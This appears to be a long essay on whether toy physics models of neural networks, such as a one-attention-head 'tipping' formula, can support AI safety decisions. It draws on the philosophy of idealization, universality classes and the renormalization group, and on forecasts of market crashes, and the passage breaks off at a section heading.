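# When Toy Physics Models of Neural Networks Should Inform Safety Decisions

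## Toy models, idealization and the safety decisions at stake

A toy model is a very simple, highly idealized model that scientists build to solve or understand completely, not to copy the real thing in detail. Physicists have long relied on such models. For example, Ernest Ising's model of a magnet includes little more than the pull between neighbouring atoms, but on a two-dimensional grid it reproduces the abrupt way a magnet loses its magnetism when heated.

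More recently, physicists and physics-trained researchers have built toy models of neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some have drawn conclusions about safety, such as when a chatbot's answers will turn harmful or how training shapes what a network learns. Whether such a conclusion can support a decision about a real system depends on what the toy model gets wrong and on the decision itself.

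### Neural networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps, mostly multiplications and additions. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a score for every token that could come next. A chatbot writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the function again.

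The function's parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Engineers start with random values for them and then train the network. They feed it examples, compute a single number (the loss) that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and shift every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with one parameter shows the procedure. Suppose the function is f(x) = θx and the only example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The loss is the squared error, (2θ − 6)². At θ = 1, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16. Each step subtracts the slope times a small number, the learning rate, from θ. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step moves θ to 1.8 and lowers the loss to 5.76. Further steps bring θ close to 3, where the loss is zero.

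Anyone can see that this network triples its input, but nobody can work out what a chatbot does in the same way, even though its developers can inspect all of it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that an experimenter can record every parameter and intermediate value, and knows the training rule exactly. They attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. Modern systems regularly have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens, and what any one parameter contributes depends on the others and on the input. A low training loss also doesn't show what the network will do with a request unlike any of its training examples. Developers therefore test their systems, but the tests cover a tiny share of the conversations that users will have. Theory is attractive because it might help developers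 predict how a system will behave in the rest.

### What an idealization does to a conclusion

A model's target system is the part of the world it represents, which here is usually a deployed language model or the process that trained it. A model can differ from its target by leaving something out, as a model of the planets omits their colour. It can also assume something its maker knows to be false, which is what "idealization" means here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of treating the ice in a skating rink as frictionless, when real ice has a little friction.

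A false assumption like that can leave a model very good for one question and worthless for another, even though the assumption is equally false in both cases. A puck that starts at 2 metres per second on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.02 slows to 1.95 metres per second after half a metre. A frictionless model predicts that it will still be moving at 2, an error of 2.5 per cent. But the real puck stops after about 10 metres, while the model predicts that it never stops.

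The philosopher Laymon proposed a condition, reported in the encyclopedia, that separates the two cases. Conclusions drawn from an ideal limit apply to real systems if their behaviour gets steadily closer to the ideal behaviour as the systems get closer to the ideal. The puck's early speed meets this condition, but its stopping does not, because a puck stops at any level of friction above zero.

In physics, one can usually find out which case applies because the model has a theory behind it. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) build their account of toy models on this point in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*. (They use "idealization" for both omissions and false assumptions.) They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed theory. Their example is a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet. Using Newtonian mechanics, an astronomer can add the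 other planets and calculate how far the orbit will shift.

An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. The standard example from the social sciences is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which scatters agents of two colours at random over a grid. An agent moves to an empty spot nearby if fewer than about 30 per cent of its neighbours share its colour. After a small number of rounds the grid separates into blocks of one colour, although no agent requires most of its neighbours to share its colour. The model leaves out income, education and the housing market. It cannot establish whether these factors are irrelevant to segregation in Chicago, and there is no general theory of cities that could. Reutlinger and colleagues read the model as providing a how-possibly explanation, which is an account of how segregation could come about, without the claim that it did come about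 that way.

Reutlinger and colleagues add a second example, which is closer to the case of neural networks because physicists made the model. In 2000, Drăgulescu and Yakovenko modeled people as gas molecules. Two randomly chosen people pool their money, one receives a random fraction, and the other gets the rest. Repeated many times, these trades produce the general shape of income distributions in many real economies. The mathematics comes from statistical mechanics, which is among the best-confirmed theories. But it is well confirmed for gases, and the evidence for equations in physics doesn't carry over when they are applied to something else. Reutlinger and colleagues therefore class the income model as autonomous.

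Nguyen (2020), in *It's not a game*, argues that a toy model can represent its target accurately if its users interpret it properly, and that it gives up precision in exchange for generality. On this view, people who use a toy model to make a safety decision have to justify their interpretation of it, which seems the right requirement.

Toy models of neural networks fall between the two sides of the distinction. Unlike the true rule by which families in Chicago choose a house, a network's training rule is known exactly, so a researcher can put a missing component back and rerun the experiment. But no well-confirmed theory yet predicts from that rule what a trained chatbot will do, so the researcher can't tell beforehand how much an answer will change when the component returns. For most safety questions, toy models are therefore closer to Schelling's grid than to the Sun and its planet.

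### Why physicists work on networks

Simon and colleagues think that such a theory is on its way and that it will resemble mechanics. They sort the existing work into five kinds, each with a counterpart in physics:

1. Solvable settings are networks so simplified that mathematics gives the whole course of training, much as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom exactly.
2. Simplifying limits treat a network as infinitely wide or deep, in the way that the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many molecules and still describes a real container of gas.
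3. Simple empirical laws relate a few large-scale measurements to one another, such as the power laws by which loss falls as computing power, data and network size grow.
4. Theories of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, explain for instance how to carry a learning rate over from a small network to a large one.
5. Universal behaviours are regularities that turn up in networks with different designs and different data, which suggests that the differences do not matter to them.

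Toy models in the strict sense belong mostly to the first kind. A simple example is f(x) = abx, which has two parameters in a row and is trained so that their product p = ab reaches a target s. If a and b start equal and small, and training takes very small steps on half the squared error, then dp/dt = 2p(s − p). The product hardly grows while it is tiny, then climbs steeply and levels off at s. From a starting value of 0.001, p gets halfway to a target of 3 after 1.3 units of time, and halfway to a target of 1 after 3.5.

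Larger networks of this type, which have no nonlinear steps, are called deep linear networks. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that learning in these networks splits into many such curves if the starting values and the data are suitable. The network learns the strong patterns in its data first and the weak ones later, each in a fairly sudden step. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before complex ones, so the toy model appears to capture something real about how they learn. It does not predict when a particular language model will acquire a particular skill.

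They are also explicit about the limits of another popular toy model, the linearized network, whose output is a linear function of its parameters. Theorists can predict its error on new data with some accuracy, but its internal representations barely change during training. It therefore misses feature learning, the process by which a network forms its own internal categories, and often overestimates how much data a real network needs. Because it leaves out this process, it can't help a researcher predict which concepts a chatbot will learn.

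Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason for developing the theory. They want it to provide "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" and observe that "it is difficult to regulate a technology that we cannot clearly describe". This is a goal for a mature theory. They also ask that the theory be explicit about what it cannot describe.

### Four decisions

Some researchers have not waited for the mature theory. The clearest case is a series of papers by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University. They start with a single attention head, the component of a language model that weighs the earlier tokens when the model produces the next one. They then derive a formula for "tipping", which gives the number of good outputs a chatbot will produce before it switches to bad ones. They and their co-authors have offered versions of this model for quite different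 purposes.

One such decision is whether to release a system, or to permit it for a given use. Johnson and Huo (2025) wrote in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* that extensions of the formula would give policymakers and the public "a firm platform for discussing" AI as a personal counsellor, a medical adviser or a decision-maker on the use of force. Whoever decides on a release needs to know how often and how badly that particular system fails, but the 2025 formula had not yet been tested on a real chatbot. All the paper's data came from Johnson and Huo's own calculations with the single head.

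The next decision is how to design a warning signal. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, present the formula as a monitor that could run on a phone with no internet connection and flag an approaching switch in real time. They did test this use, on six small models of 124 to 410 million parameters. The formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, compared with 13 for a rule that always predicts an immediate switch. That three-case lead is encouraging but small, and widely used chatbots are far larger than the models tested.

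A model can also help decide which research to fund, and this is the use for which it has to meet the lowest standard. Simon and colleagues say that their theory will take sustained institutional effort. They need to persuade a funder only that the early results are promising and that experiments can check them.

The last decision is about legal responsibility. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) apply the one-head model to lawyers who filed court papers with invented precedents. They argue that fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk". In their worked example, the chatbot gives six sound pieces of legal reasoning and then invents a case, but the count of six follows from numbers they assigned to each type of content. They call the model an intentional simplification and concede that courts can sanction such lawyers without the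 model. A few months later, two of the four authors wrote of the one-head model's "massive over-simplifications" in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026), and noted that legal commentary had taken it up anyway. They gave this as a reason to work out a version with many layers.

The same model can serve some of these purposes and fail others. If the tipping mechanism is real but the formula misjudges the moment of the switch by a factor of ten, the funder has lost little, since the money went into testing a real mechanism. A lawyer can still argue that the vendor could have foreseen sudden failures. The warning signal, however, is useless, because it comes long after the harm or so early that users learn to ignore it. If instead the formula predicts well on the systems tested so far, but for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, the monitor works, at least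 until the systems change, but the legal argument from the machine's design fails. The person who must decide on a release doesn't learn how much harm to expect in either case. The evidence each decision needs also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Physicists who work on AI safety raise many of these doubts themselves. They ask which safety questions physics can answer, when a linear or bell-curve approximation is safe to use for a neural network, and at what point a toy model stops applying. They worry that words such as "universality" and "locality" have exact meanings in physics but may be only analogies elsewhere, and that theorists are too fond of simplicity. A more basic question is whether the tricks and intuitions of physics work in physics only because the rest of physics supports them. This question again concerns the difference between embedded and autonomous models.

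The physicist Ziming Liu gives the most practical answer so far in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026). Liu addresses the common complaint that a result in a toy model may fail in a real one, or hold there for entirely different reasons. Liu's remedy is interpolation, which means moving from the toy to the real system one feature at a time. If the behaviour changes on the way, the researcher knows which feature caused the change. The researcher can vary the network and the data separately. (Liu counts even a full-sized language model as a toy if it trains on simple artificial tasks, a wider use of the term than the one adopted here.) In one of Liu's examples, an image generator behaved strangely on a standard collection of small photographs. A tiny network with two-dimensional data behaved the same way, but it was unclear whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the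 full network and cutting the data down to ten pictures, one for each class.

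## Universality classes and minimal model explanations

Liu's interpolation deals with the differences between a toy model and its target one at a time, and a real language model differs from a toy in many ways. In a few parts of physics, researchers can show at once that a whole range of details doesn't affect a particular behaviour, so a crude model that gets all those details wrong will still get the behaviour right. This is probably the best defence a toy model can have. Physicists developed it to explain phase transitions, and it depends on conditions that are easy to forget outside physics.

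### Critical points and exponents

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the large-scale state of a material. When water boils in an open kettle, its density drops suddenly as liquid turns into vapour. At higher pressures water boils at a higher temperature, and the densities of the liquid and the vapour lie closer together. The difference between them disappears at the critical point, which for water is at 647 K (374 °C) and more than 200 times atmospheric pressure. Beyond this point water is a single fluid, neither liquid nor gas in the ordinary sense.

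Similarly, a magnet's magnetization shrinks smoothly as the magnet heats up and reaches zero at a critical temperature. To compare such cases, physicists choose an order parameter, a physical quantity that is zero in one of the two phases but not in the other (Sullivan 2019, *Universality caused*). For a fluid it is the difference in density between liquid and vapour, and for a magnet it is the net magnetization. In an alloy of two metals, it measures how far the atoms depart from a random arrangement. Physicists have no general method for finding an order parameter, so they have to look for one in each new kind of system.

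Just below the critical temperature, the order parameter follows a power law:

Ψ ∝ ε^β, with ε = (Tc − T)/Tc.

Here Ψ is the order parameter, T is the temperature, Tc is the critical temperature, and ε is the distance between T and Tc as a fraction of Tc. The critical exponent β determines how steeply the order parameter falls as T approaches Tc. If a material moves 100 times closer to its critical temperature, the order parameter shrinks by a factor of 10 when β is 1/2, 5 when β is 0.35, and 1.8 when β is 1/8.

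Very different materials have the same β. In 1945 the chemist E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, each relative to its own critical density and temperature, and all the points fell on one curve. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) gives the following exponents, from data that the physicist Leo Kadanoff presented in 1971.

| System | β |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide and xenon, liquid and vapour | 0.35 |
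| Superfluid helium | 0.359 |
| Ising model in three dimensions | 0.315 |
| Ising model in two dimensions | 1/8 |
| Mean field theory | 1/2 |

The Ising model is a grid of "spins", each of which points up or down, and neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree. It contains no molecules or flow, and it describes even magnets poorly, since it contradicts the quantum mechanics that physicists later found behind magnetism. Yet its exponent is close to that of carbon dioxide in three dimensions, though far off in two. The exponent evidently depends much more on the number of dimensions than on the shape of a carbon dioxide molecule.

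Mean field theory is a further simplification, in which each spin responds to the average of all the others instead of to its neighbours. This changes the exponent to 1/2, even though it seems a much smaller distortion than replacing a fluid with a grid of arrows. Mean field theory leaves out fluctuations, the patches of aligned spins that form and dissolve, which dominate near the critical point. Nobody could have told which of the two models would give the better answer from a list of their false assumptions.

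The table also shows that a match in one number proves little. Carbon dioxide's value is closer to superfluid helium's than to the Ising model's. Batterman groups all three together because their exponents agree within experimental error. But Rodriguez (2021), in *Idealizations and Analogies*, follows the standard classification and puts helium in a different group, because its order parameter has two components while carbon dioxide's, the density difference, has only one. Rodriguez gives a β of about 0.33 for fluids, for alloys of two metals, and for magnets whose magnetization can point in only two directions.

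A better comparison uses more than one exponent. Heat capacity and compressibility also follow power laws near the critical point, with exponents α and γ, and together with β these satisfy α + 2β + γ = 2. In the two-dimensional Ising model, for example, α is 0, β is 1/8 and γ is 7/4. Equations of this kind leave only two exponents independent, so a physicist who has measured those two can calculate the rest.

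### Stability under changes of detail

A universality class is a set of systems with the same large-scale behaviour despite different small-scale details, because those details are irrelevant to it. Batterman, following Kadanoff, defines the class by a kind of stability. Imagine a dial, λ, that gradually turns one system into another. At λ = 0, each spin in an Ising magnet interacts only with its nearest neighbours. As λ rises to 1, it comes to interact just as strongly with the next-nearest ones. Suppose that at λ = 0 the magnetization is some function m₀(h, ε), where h is an outside magnetic field. Then at any other setting of the dial, near the critical point, it is

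M = a · m₀(bh, cε).

The numbers a, b and c depend on λ, as does the critical temperature from which we measure ε, but the function m₀ does not. Changing λ therefore stretches the curve without changing its shape. Two systems belong to the same class if varying some such parameter turns one into the other without changing the scaling behaviour.

Some changes to a system do change its universality class. Replacing the Ising model, in which spins point only up or down, with the Heisenberg model, in which they can point in any direction in space, changes the symmetry of the order parameter and therefore the class. Replacing nickel with iron changes neither. Kadanoff hypothesized that the class depends only on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the ordered state. In each class, he wrote, "only the names of the variables are changed". Rodriguez adds that these two features determine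 the class only if the interactions in the system are short-range.

This definition requires more than a resemblance between two systems. Guggenheim's eight fluids resembled one another, but his plot alone could not show how a ninth would behave. Stability covers changes that nobody has tried yet, so establishing it requires an argument about the space of possible systems, including unmeasured ones.

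### One renormalization step by hand

The argument comes from the renormalization group, a mathematical procedure that repeatedly averages out small-scale detail and shows which details stop mattering. The calculations are long and approximate in most applications, but for a one-dimensional Ising model, which is a chain of spins, they are exact and fit on half a page. The version here follows *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (Singh and Singh, 2024).

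Each spin S is +1 or −1. The coupling K is the strength of the pull between neighbours divided by Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, so a cold chain has a large K. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to a product with one factor for each pair of neighbours, e^K if the two agree and e^(−K) if they differ.

Take three spins in a row and remove the middle one by adding up the contributions of its two possible values:

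- If the outer spins agree, the middle one agrees with both or with neither, and the sum is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), which equals 2 cosh 2K.
- If the outer spins differ, the middle one agrees with exactly one of them whichever way it points, and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2.

Agreement between the outer spins is therefore favoured by a ratio of cosh 2K to 1. Now look for a coupling K′ that would produce the same ratio if the outer spins were direct neighbours. Direct neighbours with coupling K′ have a ratio of e^(K′) to e^(−K′), or e^(2K′) to 1. Setting the two ratios equal gives

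K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

Doing this along the whole chain removes every second spin. The remaining spins have a new coupling but exactly the same statistics as before. Repeating the step takes the coupling from K = 1 to 0.66, then to 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The formula is equivalent to tanh K′ = (tanh K)². Since tanh K is always less than 1, repeated squaring drives it to zero.

A fixed point is a value that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has two: K = 0, where the spins are independent of one another, and K = ∞, where they all agree. Every chain at a temperature above absolute zero flows to K = 0, so widely spaced spins behave much like a series of coin tosses, however strong the pull between neighbours. A chain that starts at K = 3 loses only about 0.35 in each of the first few steps, so one has to zoom out further before the spins look independent, but the starting coupling doesn't change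 the end result. Because all these chains flow to the same fixed point, there is no phase transition at any temperature above zero.

Singh and Singh repeat the exercise on a chain whose couplings alternate between two values, K₁ and K₂. They remove two spins at a time, which gives tanh K₁′ = (tanh K₁)² tanh K₂, and the same formula with the labels swapped for K₂′. If the couplings start at 1 and 0.5, they fall to 0.27 and 0.16 after one step, and to about 0.012 and 0.007 after two. The alternating and uniform chains differ in their details, but those differences vanish and both chains reach the same fixed point. Batterman uses flow to the same fixed point as the general test for whether systems belong to the same universality class.

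In two or more dimensions, another fixed point lies between zero and infinity, and it corresponds to the critical point. If the coupling is slightly too weak, it flows away from this point towards zero, and if it is slightly too strong, it flows towards infinity. Only a system at exactly its critical temperature flows into the point. Kadanoff divided such grids into blocks of, say, nine spins, replaced each block with one spin that pointed the way the majority did, shrank the grid to its old spacing, and found the couplings that best described the new spins. Batterman calls the last step "to a certain extent an art".

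The exponents come from the flow near this fixed point. Suppose each step doubles the spacing between spins and multiplies a small deviation ε from the critical temperature by a factor r. The correlation length, ξ, is roughly the distance over which spins tend to agree, measured in grid spacings. Doubling the spacing halves ξ, so ξ(rε) = ½ ξ(ε). The power law ξ ∝ ε^(−ν) solves this equation, with ν = ln 2 / ln r. In the two-dimensional Ising model, r is 2, so ν is 1 and the correlation length becomes ten times as large when the temperature is ten times closer to its critical value.

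The factor r is a property of the fixed point, so every system that flows there has the same r and hence the same ν. The critical temperature depends on where in the space of systems the flow starts, and therefore on the system's details. For example, the Ising model's critical temperature is 2.27 (in units of the pull between neighbours) on a square grid and 3.64 on a triangular grid, while β is 1/8 on both.

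All this is an idealization, because only an infinitely large system can have an infinite correlation length. Batterman argues that a large real system near its critical point starts out close to the ideal one, so the flow around the fixed point also describes the real system. The description improves as the system gets larger, which meets Laymon's requirement that a real system steadily approach the ideal before anyone applies an ideal limit to it.

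### What makes a caricature explanatory

Physicists use these results to justify models that look nothing like their targets. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) gave a general account of how such models explain. A minimal model explanation, in their sense, uses a caricature and justifies it by showing that the omitted details do not affect the behaviour. Their main example is the lattice gas, a computer model of a fluid. Its particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and each moves one place at a time in one of six directions. When particles meet and their momenta cancel out, their directions rotate by 60 degrees. With thousands of particles and some averaging, the model reproduces the parabolic velocity profile of a real fluid in a pipe, which moves fastest in the middle and slower towards the walls.

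Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Fluids made of very different molecules obey the same large-scale equations, the Navier–Stokes equations. What needs explaining is this common pattern, and not how one particular fluid flows.
2. The lattice gas shows the pattern too, although almost everything about it is false of real fluids.
3. The lattice gas and real fluids do share three features. Particles affect only those near them (locality), the number of particles and the total momentum stay constant (conservation), and no direction is special (symmetry). But a list of shared features does not yet explain the pattern. One must also answer three questions. Why are these features necessary for it? Why are the remaining details irrelevant? And why do such different fluids have these features in common?
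4. The renormalization group answers them. It strips away the details that make no difference, and the features that survive in every system with the same fixed point are the ones that count.
5. So the lattice gas is explanatory because there is a demonstration that it belongs to the same class as real fluids. The accuracy with which it represents any of them is not the reason.

Few people would dispute the first two steps. The fourth is secure only where someone can carry out the mathematics. Batterman and Rice extend their account to Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If males are rare, parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren, so that tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. The explanation is good, but nobody has a renormalization group for animal populations. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized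 Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, points out that Batterman and Rice do not name a method to replace it.

### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Philosophers have mostly disputed the third and fifth steps. *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (Lange, 2015) raised three objections, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (McKenna, 2021) answered each.

One objection to minimal model explanations is that they should work in both directions. The lattice gas and a bucket of water are members of the same class, so if shared membership allows the lattice gas to explain the water, it should also allow the water to explain the lattice gas, and no scientist explains things that way. McKenna replies that the mathematics that picks out the class explains a pattern across many systems, and that the model was never supposed to explain the water. This answers the objection, but it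 limits what the model offers someone who wants to know about one particular system, such as a person deciding whether to release a chatbot. For that person, a minimal model is useful only after someone has established the class and shown that the chatbot belongs to it.

Lange also suspects that the account reduces to the view it opposes. Batterman and Rice deny that a model explains by sharing features with its target, but if the model and target flow to the same fixed point, that is surely a feature they share. McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice never denied that there are common features. On this reading, they distinguish how accurate a model has to be from what makes it explanatory, and reaching a particular fixed point is not a standard of accuracy. This reading seems right, though the disagreement is now partly about what to call a common feature.

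The remaining objection is that an explanation need not answer the three questions. Lange argues that an explanation of fluid flow by a symmetry is not incomplete merely because it "provokes but fails to answer the question of why the symmetry obtains". McKenna replies that without answers we could not tell whether the success of the lattice gas was more than "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail", or how far engineers could rely on the resemblance. For practical purposes this is McKenna's most important point, because an engineer wants to use the model on a pipe that nobody has tested, and a record of past agreement doesn't show whether the new pipe differs in a way that matters.

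Batterman's own reply to Lange is similar. The physicist Michael Fisher compared a good model to a political cartoon, which captures a face by emphasizing its important features. Lange took this to support the common-features view. Batterman agrees that the cartoon and the face have features in common, but asks why those features are the important ones. Citing dimension and symmetry without answering this question restates the universality without explaining it.

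### Povich's alternative

Povich also attacks the fourth step, arguing that the renormalization group shows that certain details are irrelevant but not why. Someone can know the first without the second. For example, a person can know that the cerebellum seems to make no difference to consciousness, although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, without knowing why. The renormalization group also doesn't explain why water has the symmetry in question and some liquid crystals lack it. Explaining that requires studying the liquid crystals, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and so pick out a direction.

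Povich also doubts that an explanation needs these answers. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. To accept this explanation, we need to know that colour makes no difference to rolling, but not why it makes no difference or how apples and bowling balls both came to be round. If citing a feature were a mistake whenever the feature itself needed explaining, nearly every scientific explanation would be mistaken.

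Povich proposes, in place of Batterman and Rice's account, that a minimal model explains a behaviour by accurately representing what that behaviour depends on, whether or not the dependence is causal. A good explanation lets us say what would have happened if things had been different. For instance, a fluid would not follow the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations if its molecules favoured one direction. On this view, the renormalization group is a method for finding the features a behaviour depends on and showing that it depends on them, rather than a source of a special kind of explanation.

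In practice, the two sides have much the same requirement. Both want evidence that the details a caricature gets wrong make no difference, and neither accepts it merely because it looks like its target or agrees with it in a few cases. Povich's example of rolling objects suggests that this evidence can be less than a full theory, which helps people who work on systems without one. But colour is an easy case, because people have seen objects of every colour roll. When people have little experience with a system, understanding why a detail is irrelevant may be the only way to predict when it will start to matter.

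### Using a class that nobody has explained

*Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* (Rice 2020) takes a less demanding position than Rice's paper with Batterman a few years earlier. It argues that membership in a universality class can justify using an idealized model even if nobody has explained why the class exists. Rodriguez also separates using universality from explaining it. A physicist can explain why xenon has a certain exponent by pointing out that xenon belongs to a class whose members all have it. This explanation takes the universality for granted, as a generalization from experiments. Explaining the universality itself is harder, and physicists did it with the renormalization group.

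Rice's example is a model of growth that Murray Eden published in 1961. It starts with one occupied site on a grid. Each step fills a randomly chosen empty site next to an occupied one. Eden noted that the model is flawed as a picture of living tissue because its cells are identical, immortal and unable to move. Researchers have nevertheless used it for epidemics, forest fires and the growth of towns.

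The model belongs to the KPZ class, named after Mehran Kardar, Giorgio Parisi and Yi-Cheng Zhang, who in 1986 wrote down a simple equation for a growing edge. If h is the height of the edge at a given point and time, then

∂h/∂t = a∇²h + b(∇h)² + F + η.

The first term on the right smooths the edge, the second makes growth depend on the slope, F is a steady drift, and η is random noise. Rice takes four conditions for membership from the mathematician Ivan Corwin:

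- Locality: changes at a site depend only on neighbouring sites.
- Smoothing: large valleys in the edge fill in quickly.
- Nonlinear slope dependence: the effective rate of vertical growth depends on the local slope, and not simply in proportion to it.
- Independent noise: the randomness at one place and time has little connection with that at others, and extreme values are rare.

Members of the class share three exponents. An edge's roughness grows as the square root of its length (exponent 1/2), so an edge 100 times as long is 10 times as rough. Roughness also grows as the cube root of time (exponent 1/3), so it doubles when the time increases eightfold. The third exponent, 3/2, relates time to length and equals the first divided by the second.

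Biologists can measure these exponents in a laboratory. Rice describes a 2011 study in which Bonachela and colleagues compared the edges of bacterial colonies with an idealized growth model. Different strains had similar exponents, which suggested a common class, but one exponent did not reliably match the KPZ value. The researchers then replaced the model's moment-to-moment noise with "quenched" noise, which stays fixed in place like bumps on a surface. The new model, which belongs to a different class called quenched KPZ, matched all the observed exponents. They also found that the match did not require irregular cell shapes, long-range movement or the substances that bacteria release.

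This is encouraging because the claim of membership was testable and turned out to be wrong. A researcher who had only checked the four conditions by eye, or measured just one of the exponents that fit, would have put the colonies in the wrong class. The match with the second class is less encouraging, because the researchers chose that class after seeing the data and could hardly have kept a model that failed to match. A stronger test would be to predict the exponents of a new strain, or of the same strain on a different surface.

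Someone studying neural networks might realistically meet Rice's standard, because it requires measurements rather than a proof, but the conclusions it allows are correspondingly narrower. A class based on experiments with ten systems supports conclusions about an eleventh of the same sort. It gives much less assurance about a system that differs from all ten in some new respect, where only an argument for stability would help.

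### What carries over from the model to the target

Anyone who relies on a toy model on grounds of universality therefore has to show that the model and the target are in the same class. They can derive the flow to a common fixed point, measure several exponents in both systems, or check a list of conditions already shown to be sufficient. Pointing out that a simplification is customary isn't enough. Batterman criticizes even physicists for beginning some calculations with an equation for the order parameter alone, which already omits the microscopic details. Such an equation can yield correct exponents, but it cannot explain why the details were irrelevant, because whoever wrote it down assumed that they were.

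Few demonstrations of universality exist outside the traditional cases. *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling* (2026) observes that successful derivations of quantitative universality are often limited to the neighbourhood of critical points. Biologists would like classes of systems that share a qualitative behaviour, but there is no equivalent of the renormalization group for these yet. The paper offers only an intuition, based on simulations, that such a method may be possible.

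However, *Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems* (Okumura, 2026) extends the method to a wide range of nonlinear equations and gives explicit criteria for deciding which terms are irrelevant. For diffusion, rigorous mathematical results partly support the class that Okumura identifies. Most of the other classes are new, and Okumura presents them as predictions for experimenters to test. Such a criterion is much more useful than a general appeal to universality because it can be wrong in a definite way. Whether neural networks satisfy any such criterion is a separate question.

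Even when a system certainly belongs to a model's universality class, only some of the model's predictions apply to it. Water, carbon dioxide, xenon and neon are in the same class and have the same exponents, but their critical temperatures are 647 K, 304 K, about 290 K and about 44 K. The critical temperature and the numbers a, b and c that stretch the magnetization curve are non-universal, meaning that they differ between members of a class. Researchers cannot find the temperature at which the distinction between liquid water and steam disappears by studying the Ising model or carbon dioxide. They have to measure it in water or calculate it from the properties of water molecules.

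Universality is still useful to someone who makes such measurements. Suppose a fluid has a critical temperature of 600 K, and at 594 K its liquid is denser than its vapour by 300 kilograms per cubic metre. At 599.4 K the fluid is ten times closer to the critical point, so with β = 0.33 the density difference should fall to about 140, whereas mean field theory would give 95. Two measurements on the fluid and one exponent from a toy model are thus enough to predict the difference at a temperature where nobody has measured it. But if the critical temperature is really 599 K, the difference at 599.4 K is zero, and the prediction is wrong even though the exponent is correct.

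This restriction is awkward for safety decisions because the quantities people most want to know tend to be non-universal. The one-head model of chatbots, for example, is meant to predict how many good outputs a chatbot gives before its first bad one. If the model and a commercial chatbot belonged to the same universality class, a developer might be justified in inferring the form of the switch to bad outputs, such as whether it is sudden or gradual. But the number of outputs before the switch would be more like a critical temperature, which varies within a class, so the developer would have to measure it on the chatbot itself. Forecasts of the date of a market crash face the same difficulty.

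## Forecasting a tipping point: market crashes and ocean circulation

Researchers in two fields have used a minimal model of abrupt change to estimate when a particular system would change. One group forecast crashes in financial markets, and the other forecast the collapse of a large ocean current. Nobody can measure the date of a future event the way a physicist measures a fluid's critical temperature, by heating a sample and repeating the experiment. Critics have examined both sets of forecasts closely.

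### A crash as a critical point

In 2000, Anders Johansen, Olivier Ledoit and Didier Sornette published a model in which traders suddenly all sell for much the same reason that the spins in a magnet line up. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena* (Jhun, Palacios and Weatherall, 2017) gives a detailed and sympathetic account of the model.

The model starts with the hazard rate h(t), which is the chance per unit of time that a crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a crash would cut a share's price by 20 per cent, and the hazard rate is 2 per cent a day. Holding the share for a day then carries an expected loss of 0.4 per cent, so traders will hold it only if the price rises by about that much on each day without a crash. The price therefore climbs faster as a crash becomes more likely:

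ln [p(t)/p(t₀)] = k ∫ h(τ) dτ, integrated from t₀ to t.

Here p is the price and k is the fraction of it that a crash would destroy. This much comes from the standard economic theory of rational bubbles, in which people knowingly pay more than an asset is worth because they expect its price to keep rising.

The physics enters with the shape of the hazard rate. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette place traders on a network, where each is either buying or selling and tends to imitate its neighbours, like a spin in the Ising model. Near a magnet's critical temperature, its response to a weak outside field follows a power law, because spins far apart begin to act together. The three assumed that the hazard rate has the same form, with time in place of temperature:

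h(t) ≈ b(tc − t)^(−α), with α between 0 and 1.

If α is 1/2, for example, the daily risk is ten times higher one day before the critical time tc than it was 100 days before. A crash is most likely at tc, but because α is less than 1, the total risk up to tc is finite and the bubble may end without a crash. This power law is an educated guess, and Jhun and colleagues stress that nobody derived it from a model of traders.

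Before some crashes, prices also swing up and down at a quickening pace. To capture this, the model makes the exponent a complex number, which adds a cosine to the formula for the price:

ln p(t) ≈ A − B(tc − t)^β + C(tc − t)^β cos[ω ln(tc − t) + φ].

The exponent β is 1 minus the real part of α. The first two terms describe a price that rises ever more steeply towards a finite peak. The third term adds "log-periodic" swings, each shorter than the one before by a constant factor. If the factor is 2, the peaks could come 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before tc.

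An analyst fits the formula to past prices by adjusting seven numbers, including tc. The theory doesn't supply the value of tc, and small errors in the data can change the estimate a lot. Suppose prices peak in months 0, 8 and 12. Each gap is half the one before, so the peaks converge on month 16, the predicted time of the crash. If noise moves the middle peak to month 9, the same reasoning puts the crash at month 13.5. If noise moves it to month 7, the
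 predicted crash moves to month 24.5.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

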